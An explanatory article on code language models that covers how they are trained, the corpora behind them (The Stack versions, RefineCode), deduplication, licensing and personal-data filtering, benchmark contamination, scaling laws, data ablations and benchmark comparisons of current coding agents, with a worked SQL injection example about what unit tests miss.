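# Code language models: training data, studies of the code they write, and the benchmarks that compare them

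## What code language models are and how their output is judged

A code language model is a language model that writes, completes or changes program code. Some are trained mainly for programming. Others are general-purpose models that are good at code but can also do things like draft letters and answer medical questions. Programmers mostly use them through products such as GitHub Copilot, which began by suggesting code inside the editor, or Claude Code, which takes a task typed into a terminal and carries it out on the user's files.

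### Predicting the next token

Nearly all of these models take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. If a function's inputs are `price` and `quantity` and the text so far ends with `return price *`, a decent model puts most of its probability on `quantity`, some on a number such as `1.2`, and next to none on an unrelated word such as `banana`. To write code, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a mask inside the network keeps each position from drawing on anything that comes after it.

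Training also has the model predict the next token. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the token is `quantity` and the model gave it 90%, the penalty is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). If the model gave it 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty.

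Developers first train the model on a very large corpus, a stage called pre-training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex, the model from which the current line of products descends. OpenAI took GPT models already trained on ordinary text and continued training them on 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public software projects on the hosting site GitHub. The training penalty does not depend on whether the code runs, so a model that reproduces a bug common in the corpus will score well.

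The second stage, post-training, uses instructions, demonstrations and rewards to train the model to write code that people can use. The Codex paper describes a small, early version of this stage. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises, rose from 28.8% to 37.7% after further training on standalone functions known to be correct. Rewards came into wide use later. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

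The checking program is usually a set of unit tests, each of which calls one piece of code with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected answer. Chen and colleagues showed why such tests are useful by having the improved model write 100 answers to each problem. Choosing the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability solved 44.5% of the problems, while choosing an answer that passed the tests solved 77.5%. Choosing by probability was correct more often than choosing at random, but in a third of the problems it missed a correct answer that was among the 100.

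### A line, a function, a whole project

Code language models are used for very different tasks. In code completion, the model suggests the next bit of code while the programmer types, using the text before the cursor and sometimes the text after it. The programmer reads the suggestion and either accepts it or keeps typing. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds if someone notices it.

Writing a whole function is a larger task. The model gets a description in English, perhaps with the function's name and inputs, and returns the code. Much of the early research used tasks of this size because a few unit tests can check the result. The programmer still has to add the function to a real program and see whether it works there.

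*The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a loop, with tools for reading and writing files, running commands and running tests, which continues until it reaches the goal or hits a stopping condition. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, executes the commands that the model requests, returns their output as new text, and sets limits on time and money. Given a complaint that a search omits customers with double-barrelled names, an agent might look for the search function, open the file, write a test that fails, change the code, run all the project's tests, discover that it has broken something in another folder, and revise the change. At the end it often submits a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) merges or rejects.

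For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real open-source projects. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Agents took a median of 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model, and the number of steps had little to do with the score. The harness determines which tools an agent has and when it must stop, so the same model may score higher or lower in a different harness.

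### From Codex to December 2026

Autocompletion is older than any of this. *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces it to rule-based tools in the programming editors of the 1990s. Deep TabNine, which suggested code with a neural network, appeared in July 2019 and GitHub Copilot in June 2021, according to the chronology in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). A version of Codex powered Copilot. (OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for its coding agent, which is a different thing.)

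At first, it was unclear whether a good code model needed to learn from anything besides code. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3, which had been trained on general text, sped up training but gave no better final result than starting from scratch. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) then introduced PolyCoder, an open model trained only on code in several languages, which predicted C code better than Codex did. Other specialised models followed, including StarCoder, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. Jiang and colleagues distinguish specialised models from general ones by their training data. Specialised models learn from a large amount of code and a smaller amount of text and mathematics, while general models learn from the reverse mix. Some specialised models began as general ones and were then pre-trained further on code.

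Chat assistants arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by the first attempts at agents. AutoGPT and similar agents of 2023 could already write files and retry, but the models they used could not sustain this. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source projects, the best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Agents that could work through a whole project from the command line followed in 2024 and 2025.

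Specialised models no longer get better results than general-purpose ones on coding benchmarks, though the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) still rated them higher in November 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a leaderboard called *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, which averages three sets of tasks: changes to real projects, work in a terminal, and technical questions about code. In the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 18 November, three general-purpose models were close enough to count as tied for most purposes. Google's Neon scored 59 in Google's own harness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 58.

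Better evidence comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains specialised models for it. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares Cognition's newest model with competing models on five coding benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead on all five, although Cognition has a commercial reason to prefer the opposite result. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a maintainer could merge the change, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.3 and Cognition's model scores 41.3. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, the scores are 65.8 and 50.0.

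Cognition's models also show that a "specialised" code model can be a general model with further training. Cognition built SWE-2.1 by post-training Kimi K3 for software work, as it had done for the earlier SWE-2, rather than pre-training a model from scratch. Kimi K3 is an open model that its maker, Kimi, presents as equally suited to knowledge work and reasoning. The extra training can make a large difference. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that a smaller model scored 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 3.2% for Inkling-Small, the open model it was built on. However, FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, and gains on it may not carry over to others. SWE-2.1 scores twice as high as Kimi K3.1, a newer Kimi model, on FrontierCode 2.0 but almost ten points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

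General models also get specialized training in coding. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning (training by rewards) on coding tasks before Cognition began working on it. Code models and general models now differ mostly in how much coding practice they get in post-training, and who gives it. The distinction still has some use because general progress does not always improve coding. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities but was level with it as a coding agent.

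### One function, three questions

All the scores so far concern whether code does its job. That leaves out a good deal, as a small invented example will show. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that looks up a customer by name, and gets this:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    name = tidy_name(name)
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
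```

Above `find_customer`, the model has written a thirty-line helper, `tidy_name`, that removes titles such as "Dr" and reduces double spaces to single ones. The third line of `find_customer` pastes the tidied name into a query in SQL, the language programs use to work with databases.

To check that the code works, the programmer sets up a database with two customers, Alice and Bob, and writes two unit tests. A search for Alice should return her number and email address, and a search for Zoe should return an empty list. Both tests pass. If these were the tests for a benchmark task, the model would get full marks.

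Is it safe? Somebody visits the company's website and types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The query now ends in `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the database returns the email address of every customer. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks there is, and the remedy takes one line:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
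```

Here the name is sent separately from the query, and the database treats it as data whatever it contains. The two versions return the same results for Alice and Zoe, so the tests don't distinguish them. A test with a customer called O'Brien would have revealed the difference, because the apostrophe makes the first version crash, but whoever writes the tests has to think of including such a name.

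Static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, can also find the flaw. An analysis tool follows `name` from the function's input into the text of the query and raises a warning, typically with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw. SQL injection is CWE-89. The warning is a false alarm if the only code that calls `find_customer` takes its names from a fixed list, because no attacker can then exploit the flaw. The tool also misses any flaw for which it has no rule.

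Suppose that `tidy_name` matches, line for line, a helper in somebody else's project. Whether the company may use it then depends on the project's licence, which published code normally has. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, allows reuse on light conditions, usually that the notice stays with the code. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a work derived from the code to pass it on under the same terms, source code included. If the helper came from a GPL project, a company that ships the function inside a closed product could have to release the product's source code, but a company that only runs the program on its own machines would not. Whether copying thirty lines is enough to trigger this obligation is contested in copyright law. Neither running the function nor scanning it for security flaws shows where it came from, so somebody has to compare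 its text with published code.

The three answers vary independently. The one-line fix for the injection vulnerability leaves the copied helper in place, and writing a new `tidy_name` to resolve the licence problem doesn't remove the vulnerability. Neither change affects the test results. A function that returned an empty list for every name would be useless, even though it would be safe and not copied from anyone.

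Researchers therefore use several methods. They read published training datasets, train models with and without certain data, run test suites and audit those suites for mistakes. They also ask maintainers to review the code, search it for flaws in the laboratory, run experiments with working developers, and look through public repositories. The results can disagree even when no one has made a mistake, because the methods cover different code and define failure differently. Even two measures of the same skill can disagree. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the research institute Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its software engineering index, 167 to 164. But on the 100 tasks in Pigott, Astra scored 63.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. Pigott kept the tasks that current frontier models found hard and ran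 every model on a single platform, and either choice could explain part of the gap.

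## What published datasets and model reports say about training data

Much of what the public knows about training data for code comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration. ServiceNow, a business software company, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, set it up in September 2022. BigCode published two versions of a code corpus called The Stack and trained its StarCoder models on them. Hugging Face published a third version in 2026. Anyone can download the corpora and read how they were built.

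### Collecting the files

To build the first version of its corpus, BigCode took repository names from GHArchive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and copied all of those repositories. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of this raw collection as 102 TB in one place and 92 TB in another. BigCode kept 6.4 TB for the published corpus, less than a tenth by either figure.

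Licences account for much of the loss. The first release, which BigCode described in *The Stack* (2022), covered 30 popular programming languages. BigCode had 29.6 TB of files in those languages, and 3.1 TB carried a licence it counted as permissive. Removing near-copies cut that to 1.45 TB. (The 6.4 TB belongs to a later release with 358 languages and counts the near-copies.)

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues began The Stack v2 with source code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They took the latest version of each GitHub project's main branch that the archive held in September 2023. Source code made up 775 billion of the 913 billion tokens on which they trained the largest StarCoder2 model. The rest included notebooks, documentation, Stack Overflow answers, mathematics, discussions of bugs, and pull requests, which they added so that the model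 would see how people change code as well as finished code. They kept 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests, after dropping those that bots had opened or that nobody had approved or merged, and removing some from projects with a great many.

The third version of The Stack comes from a new crawl of GitHub, finished in August 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the crawl covered 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion files. The corpus lists all of these files but leaves out the contents of 28.3 billion because they were binary, too large, or not in a programming language that the detection software recognised.

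### Reading the licences

Lozhkov and colleagues found a licence in GitHub's activity data for only about 3% of repositories. For the rest, they ran the program ScanCode on files likely to mention a licence, such as `LICENSE` or `README`, and applied any licence it found to every file in the same folder and its subfolders.

The first version of The Stack included only permissively licensed code. The second and third also include files for which licence-detection software found no licence. Their standard is looser, because publishing code without a licence doesn't give other people permission to reuse it. Lozhkov and colleagues left out copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its developers felt about its use in training and partly because there was little of it.

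After running its first experiments, BigCode discovered that its list of permissive licences mistakenly included the MPL, LGPL and EPL, which are weak copyleft licences. The affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, and BigCode corrected the list in the next release.

Other errors would be much harder to spot. ScanCode, as BigCode used it, doesn't open ordinary source files. If a programmer copies a helper from a GPL project into a project whose top-level licence is MIT, the corpus will label the helper MIT, even if the GPL notice is still in the first lines of the file. BigCode warns that its detector may have misclassified some repositories, but doesn't estimate how many.

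### Removing copies with MinHash

Programmers often copy code. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 75% of the files collected for RefineCode, another large corpus, were exact duplicates. A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file and comparing the fingerprints, but this method misses copies that differ only in a date or a variable name.

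To find near-copies, BigCode's later pipeline cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two files is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either file (the Jaccard similarity). If two files share 80 runs and each has 10 of its own, *s* is 80/100, or 0.8.

Comparing every pair would take far too long, since half a billion files make about 125 million billion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids this in two steps.

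The first step reduces each file to a short list of numbers, called its signature. A hash function turns every run into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each file. Two files have the same smallest number with probability *s*, because the smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any of their runs, and the files match only when it comes from a run they share. In the example, they match 80 times in 100. The program repeats this with different hash functions to build the signature. BigCode's script uses 256 hash functions.

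The second step avoids comparing all the signatures. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and two files become a candidate pair if they match on every number in at least one band. They match on a given band with probability *s*^*r*. They fail to match on all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. So they become a candidate pair with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

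With 20 bands of 5 numbers, two files with a similarity of 0.8 become a candidate pair with probability 0.9996. At 0.6 the probability is about 0.80, and at 0.4 it is 0.19. Using more bands catches more near-copies but also produces more false alarms. Hugging Face hosts deduplication code that picks the number of bands, *b*, and the numbers per band, *r*, to minimize a weighted sum of missed near-copies and false alarms.

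False matches matter because the program deletes all but one file from each group. Lozhkov and colleagues set their threshold at 0.7 and compared files only within each programming language. For the third version, Hugging Face compared files across languages and checked each candidate pair against its estimated similarity. It lists this check as a change from v2.

The formula also gives an odd result for RefineCode. Huang and colleagues report using 16 bands of 128 numbers each. With those settings, two files with a similarity of 0.8 would become a candidate pair less than once in a hundred billion times, and two with a similarity of 0.95 only about 2% of the time. With 128 bands of 16 numbers, the chance at 0.8 would be 97%. The paper may have swapped the two numbers, or this step may catch only files that are almost identical, which would fit with its removing just 6% of the data. By comparison,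 BigCode's near-copy step removed 38.6% of the files in its first release.

Among duplicate files, the third version of The Stack keeps the copy from the project with the most stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). It breaks ties by the number of forks (copies that others have made of the project), then by whether the licence is permissive. A copy in a popular project with no licence can therefore be kept instead of a permissively licensed original.

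Which copy deduplication keeps matters even more when a corpus contains every past version of each file, as newer ones sometimes do to teach models how code changes. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) examined 306 public repositories and found that the history of a typical one held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. BigCode's released deduplication script cut that to about two, but it keeps the first version it processes. With the versions in effectively random order, it kept the current one for only 40 to 52% of files. Sorting the versions newest first raised that to 94%. The Stack avoids this problem because it holds one snapshot of each repository.

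### Filtering, personal data and opt-outs

Much of what is on GitHub isn't code that a person wrote. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines, files with very long lines, auto-generated files, and files in which less than a quarter of the characters were letters, with exceptions for some formats. Fifteen volunteers also looked through samples from about 1,000 file types and rejected 130 of them. HTML shrank from 2.4 TB to 99 GB, partly because pages had to contain enough visible text and partly because of a cap.

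Huang and colleagues filtered RefineCode with more than 130 rules, some for particular languages. One is based on how often Python files use `pass`, a statement that does nothing and often marks unfinished code. They also found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of files and deleted them as repetitive and irrelevant to programming. Permissive licences usually require the notice to stay with the code, and a model trained without the notices can't learn to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues don't list licence detection among the pipeline's stages.

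Public code contains email addresses, passwords and access keys that people left there by accident. BigCode used a model called StarPII to find them. Hugging Face had paid crowd workers $39,000 to label examples of private information for this work. Lozhkov and colleagues replaced what StarPII found with placeholders, and replaced usernames in discussions with numbers. RefineCode uses search patterns instead of a model. Neither method finds everything, and Hugging Face warns that the cleaned version of its 2026 corpus may still contain keys and addresses. The full version, which it offers for people who want to do their own filtering, still contains all the personal data.

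Lozhkov and colleagues also ran an antivirus scanner, which removed 59,442 of 654 million files. The scanner relies on a list of known malware, so this figure is little evidence of how much uncatalogued malicious code the files contained.

Developers can look up their GitHub username on a page called "Am I in The Stack" and ask BigCode to remove their repositories. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the training run on X and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. It removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This small number is hard to interpret, because some developers may have been happy to be included and many more had probably never heard of the project. A request covers only repositories under the developer's own name, so copies of the code in other people's projects stay in the dataset.

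### Removing benchmark tasks

A model may do well on a benchmark partly from memory if its training data contains the benchmark's tasks. BigCode checked for this only after training its first test models. It searched its Python data for the exact wording of HumanEval tasks and found matches in 292 files of the permissively licensed set, even though it had already removed near-copies.

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues deleted files that contained HumanEval task descriptions or solutions, or text from several other benchmarks. They ignored spaces and line breaks when matching, so the filter catches reformatted solutions but can miss reworded tasks and solutions with renamed variables. Hugging Face's account of how it built the third version lists no step for removing benchmark tasks, so a developer who trains on that version has to remove them separately.

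Text matching works reasonably well for finding short benchmark exercises in training data because their wording is fixed. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bug fixes from real projects, and each fix becomes part of the project's code. Chopra found that a typical SWE-bench fix survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Developers of training sets for coding agents usually exclude either the benchmark's projects entirely or anything newer than its tasks.

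### Newer corpora, and how they reuse the old ones

The main documented corpora compare as follows. RefineCode's total includes some web pages about code and 120 billion tokens taken from The Stack v2.

| | The Stack (v1) | The Stack v2 | RefineCode | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | September 2023 | November 2023 | August 2025 |
| Languages | 358 | 619 | 607 | 713 |
| Tokens for training | about 200 billion | 775 billion | 960 billion | 4.9 trillion |
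| Files with no licence | left out | included | no licence check listed | included |

(Hugging Face's own comparison gives The Stack v2 about 550 billion tokens. The table uses the figure from Lozhkov and colleagues.)

The third version is also easier to use than the second, which supplied only file identifiers and left users to fetch the contents. Datasets can have aims besides size. *UltraData-Code* (October 2026) is about turning raw repositories into code that is dense in algorithms and organised around tasks.

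Many new training sets reuse data from older ones. *OctoLong* (2026), a project on teaching models to use long stretches of code, lists the number of samples it took from each source. Its largest code source, with 2.8 million samples, is a set that the OpenCoder team filtered from The Stack v2. A licence label that BigCode got wrong in 2023 could have passed through both projects without being rechecked. Another 1.9 million samples came from CraneCode, a set of code written by AI models. Synthetic samples have no source repository or licence file, so they can be traced only to the model that wrote them and its training data.

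A dataset's record of opt-outs goes out of date in the same way. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model released in March 2026 whose code training data included StarCoderData, the dataset behind the first StarCoder. StarCoderData reflects opt-out requests up to 9 February 2023. A later release of BigCode's *The Stack* removes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. Code from someone who opted out in 2024 is missing from that release but may still be in the data used to train EngGPT2.

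### Filling in the middle

Once the corpus is clean, developers have to arrange it into training text. Predicting each token only from the ones before it is awkward for completion in an editor, where the programmer's cursor often has code on both sides. Fill-in-the-middle training solves the problem by changing the order of the text and leaving the model as it is. Take a three-line function:

```python
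def area(width, height):
    result = width * height
    return result
```

The training program cuts out the second line and moves it to the end. In this version, the words in capitals stand for special markers:

```
BEFORE   def area(width, height):
AFTER        return result
MIDDLE       result = width * height
```

The model still reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token, but both the first line and the last now come before the missing line, so it can infer that the missing line has to define `result`. Another marker after the missing line teaches the model to stop once it has filled the gap. When a programmer uses the trained model, the editor sends the code before the cursor, the code after it, and then the MIDDLE marker, and the model writes the code that goes at the cursor.

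In real training, the cut can fall anywhere in the file. Lozhkov and colleagues picked half of the repositories and rearranged the text in about half of the files in each, so roughly three-quarters of the files kept their normal order. They also put files from the same project next to each other, whereas the training data for the first StarCoder joined random files. A model trained on files grouped by project can learn that a function in one file calls a function in another.

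### What developers disclose

In 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues sorted developers into three groups. Some, such as the makers of GPT-4 and Gemini, sold access to their models without disclosing how they built them. Others, such as the makers of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, released their models for anyone to run but did not release the training data. A few projects released the data too.

Huang and colleagues compared eight models that anyone could download, and only three of them, OpenCoder, StarCoder2 and Crystal, came with a training dataset that others could reproduce. Qwen2.5-Coder, which came without one, had the best HumanEval score, at 88.4%, against 83.5% for OpenCoder. That gap could come from the amount of training as easily as from the data, because Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 23.5 trillion tokens and OpenCoder on 2.5 trillion.

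In 2026, EngGPT2's makers named their code dataset and its sources. NVIDIA went further and published a code dataset, *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3*, labelled with the name of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

Programmers can search an open corpus for their own code, and researchers can search it for benchmark tasks. If the corpus is private, they have to rely on the developer's account or try to infer the contents from what the model writes. In 2021 OpenAI reported the source and size of the data for Codex, which is more than Lozhkov and colleagues could find for GPT-4, but a dataset's size doesn't show whether it contains a particular file.

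*CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial code, points out that the widely used code datasets draw only on public projects. Companies keep much of their software private, so a model trained on The Stack learns from little of it.

A description of a corpus also doesn't show which of its steps helped. The Stack v3 differs from v2 in source, date, size and method of removing near-copies, so if a model trained on v3 turned out better, any of these could be the reason. To find the effect of removing near-copies from the first version, BigCode had to train the same small model on the same Python files with and without that step.

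## Experiments that change the training data and measure the effect

Researchers call a comparison like BigCode's a data ablation, because only the training data differs between the models. Each one requires at least one extra training run, so nearly all of them use models far smaller than commercial ones.

### How much code a model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for more parameters or more training tokens. A scaling law helps with this choice. It is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that estimates a model's loss (the average −log *p* penalty on text outside the training data) from the model's size and the number of training tokens.

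Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code, most of it from RefineCode. They measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens of private production code, which public training files are unlikely to contain. With *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens, they fitted

loss = 0.2193 + 534.374/*N*^0.4853 + 76.0743/*D*^0.2983.

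This formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law, which researchers fitted to ordinary text in 2022. The constant is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. For a model with 2.27 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.2193 + 0.0154 + 0.0276, or about 0.262. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by 29%, while doubling the tokens cuts the last term by 19%.

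The data term shrinks slowly, so training data has to grow faster than model size to keep the loss as low as possible. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If *a* and *b* are the exponents on *N* and *D*, the loss is lowest when *D* grows in proportion to compute raised to the power *a*/(*a* + *b*). With these exponents, the best use of ten times the compute is about 4.2 times the tokens and 2.4 times the parameters. The usual recipe for ordinary text increases both by the same factor, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

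Luo and colleagues tested this by spending about the same amount of compute on three models:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

So "more data-hungry" means that the best of the three ratios was 7.5 times the one for ordinary text. The loss fell only slightly, from 0.2568 to 0.2538, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 77.4% to 77.6%. There was one model at each ratio, so chance could account for part of the gap. The practical gain may be larger, since the model with the lowest loss is also about a third the size of the one trained by the text recipe and would take less compute to run.

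The formula overestimated all three losses, by 1.7% to 3.5%. Luo and colleagues also fitted the Farseer law, a more flexible formula in which the effect of extra data depends on the size of the model. Its predictions were within 0.1% of the true loss at 150 tokens per parameter and within about 1% at the other two ratios. It also has almost no floor on the loss, so they suggest that improvement may have no fixed limit.

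They attribute the need for so much data to repetition, because a model that has learned the common patterns learns little from most new files. They didn't test this explanation, but they use it to account for the small size of most specialised code models. At 150 tokens per parameter, one pass through the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 would be enough for a model of about 33 billion parameters.

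Mixing in ordinary text might help when code is limited. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with 30% text and again with 70%. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave a lower loss at every ratio of code to parameters. They report that text helps smaller models when code is scarce, but the clearest case, at 31.6 million parameters, is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The smallest model they trained was about six times that size.

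### Which languages to train on

Another paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (December 2025), studies programming languages separately. It reports more than 1,000 experiments, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each of seven languages, the researchers trained models of ten sizes on six token budgets, for a total of 420 runs. Results for Python improved more with larger models and more data, while results for Rust levelled off sooner.

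Languages also help each other. The paper's formula for a mixed corpus replaces the token count *D* with an effective count,

*D* × (1 + γ Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼτᵢⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is a language's share of the corpus, τᵢⱼ is how much one language helps with another, and γ scales the whole effect. The sum is largest when languages that help each other, such as Java and C#, both have a sizeable share.

To test the formula, the researchers trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of educational web text. One model's data had 50 billion tokens of each language. The other's had more Python, balanced amounts of similar languages, and less of the languages that level off early. The second model had the higher average score on MultiPL-E, which consists of HumanEval problems translated into other languages, and its score was not much lower in any language.

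In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers placed programs next to their translations in the training text to teach models how languages correspond. At 7 billion parameters, this raised the average MultiPL-E score over five languages from 32.5% to 33.8%. The average hides large differences between languages, as Java rose from 14.6% to 32.3% while Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2%. The researchers call this arrangement the best way to organise the data, which is hard to accept for anyone who mainly wants Python.

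The two scaling papers also disagree about how much data to add as compute grows. For its guided mixture of languages, the December *Scaling Laws for Code* gives an exponent of 0.2186 for parameters and 0.6859 for tokens. By the calculation above, ten times the compute should go to 5.7 times the parameters and only 1.7 times the tokens, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. The December exponents come from a blend of the loss on writing code and the loss on translating it, so the two fits describe different things. Luo and colleagues' result is better supported because they compared different ratios of tokens to parameters at equal compute.

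### Filtering code and rewriting it

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, tested each step in making a Python dataset called SwallowCode. Every run continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B, an open general-purpose model from Meta, for about 50 billion tokens. Only the 8 billion tokens of Python code changed between runs, while the other 42 billion were the same text, mostly Japanese and English.

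Each score below is the percentage of HumanEval problems the model solved on its first attempt. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more tests.

| Python code in the training mix | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of The Stack v2 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| Without files that fail to compile | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| Also without files that a style checker rated below 7 out of 10 | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Remaining files rewritten for style | 48.6 | 41.1 |
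| Rewritten again to be self-contained | 54.0 | 48.1 |

The two filters removed more than 40% of the files and raised the HumanEval score by 2.6 points. That is about four of the 164 problems, and scores often moved by a point or more between checkpoints of the same run, so the effect of each filter on its own is uncertain. Fujii and colleagues also had a large model grade every file and dropped those that scored below 6, which left the HumanEval score at 39.5.

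Rewriting had a much larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, first rewrote each file to follow a style guide, with descriptive names, type annotations, error handling and explanatory comments. In a second pass, it removed dependencies on outside code, replaced slow algorithms, and turned trivial snippets into more instructive examples. The first pass took about 23,700 GPU-hours, roughly 15 times as many as one of the training runs. The dataset can be reused, which spreads that compute over more training runs.

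The rewritten code may have raised HumanEval scores partly because it resembles the test. HumanEval gives the model a function's name, inputs and description and asks for a self-contained body, and the rewritten files look much like that. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the style rewrite lowered scores by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues explain that MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, whereas models trained on the rewritten code tend to follow Python convention and write `is_power_of_two`. They dropped MBPP for this reason. The explanation is plausible, and if a naming mismatch can lower scores that much, a format match could also raise them.

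Another possibility is that the rewriting model had been trained on HumanEval and reproduced parts of it in the rewritten code. Fujii and colleagues searched SwallowCode for the wording of HumanEval's problems and found no close matches, which rules out plain copying. They checked for subtler leakage with a benchmark newer than the rewriting model's training data, but only for their mathematics dataset.

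Huang and colleagues ran ablations while building OpenCoder and got better results from removing duplicates file by file than project by project. A project-level filter compares whole projects, so it can leave many copies of a helper that programmers have pasted into otherwise different projects. Selecting files by GitHub stars gave worse results, which the researchers attributed to a loss of variety.

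A model of 1.5 billion parameters improved faster when trained on RefineCode than when trained on the training portion of The Stack v2, in runs of up to 600 billion tokens each. The two corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the comparison can't show how much RefineCode's 130 rules contributed.

Huang and colleagues found that data quality matters more than quantity in the last phase of pre-training, when the model's parameters change in ever smaller steps. OpenCoder used 100 billion tokens in this phase. About 84% came from RefineCode, most of the rest came from algorithm exercises in public code, and 3.6 billion were synthetic.

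### Synthetic problems and how developers check them

Post-training needs requests paired with good answers, which are expensive to collect from programmers, so developers often have a strong model write them. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. For the Code Alpaca dataset, ChatGPT turned 21 starting tasks into 20,000 new ones. For WizardCoder, a model rewrote existing problems into more complex ones, resulting in a set of 78,000. Problems invented this way can be rather alike, so for Magicoder, ChatGPT wrote problems inspired by random pieces of real open-source code.

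Generated code may be wrong, and running it is an easy way to check. For one part of OpenCoder's post-training data, a scoring model picks instructive pieces of code as seeds. A problem and a solution are generated from each seed, and a "teacher" model then writes test cases. The pipeline runs the solution against these tests in Python and discards any example that fails.

Running the code reliably catches crashes, but it catches misunderstandings only when the tests don't share them. Suppose the problem asks for the median of a list, and the solution sorts the list and returns the item just past the middle when the length is even. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. If the model that writes the tests makes the same mistake, the tests will expect 3, and the wrong solution will enter the training set.

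Running code also can't supply knowledge the teacher lacks. Huang and colleagues noticed that old files in the pre-training data led models to call outdated versions of libraries. So they extracted the current documentation of popular Python libraries and had the teacher write 110,000 questions and answers from it.

They also compared ways of ordering the synthetic material. Training first on about 4 million broad examples, including computer science theory, and then on about 367,000 practical coding examples improved results on both kinds of task.

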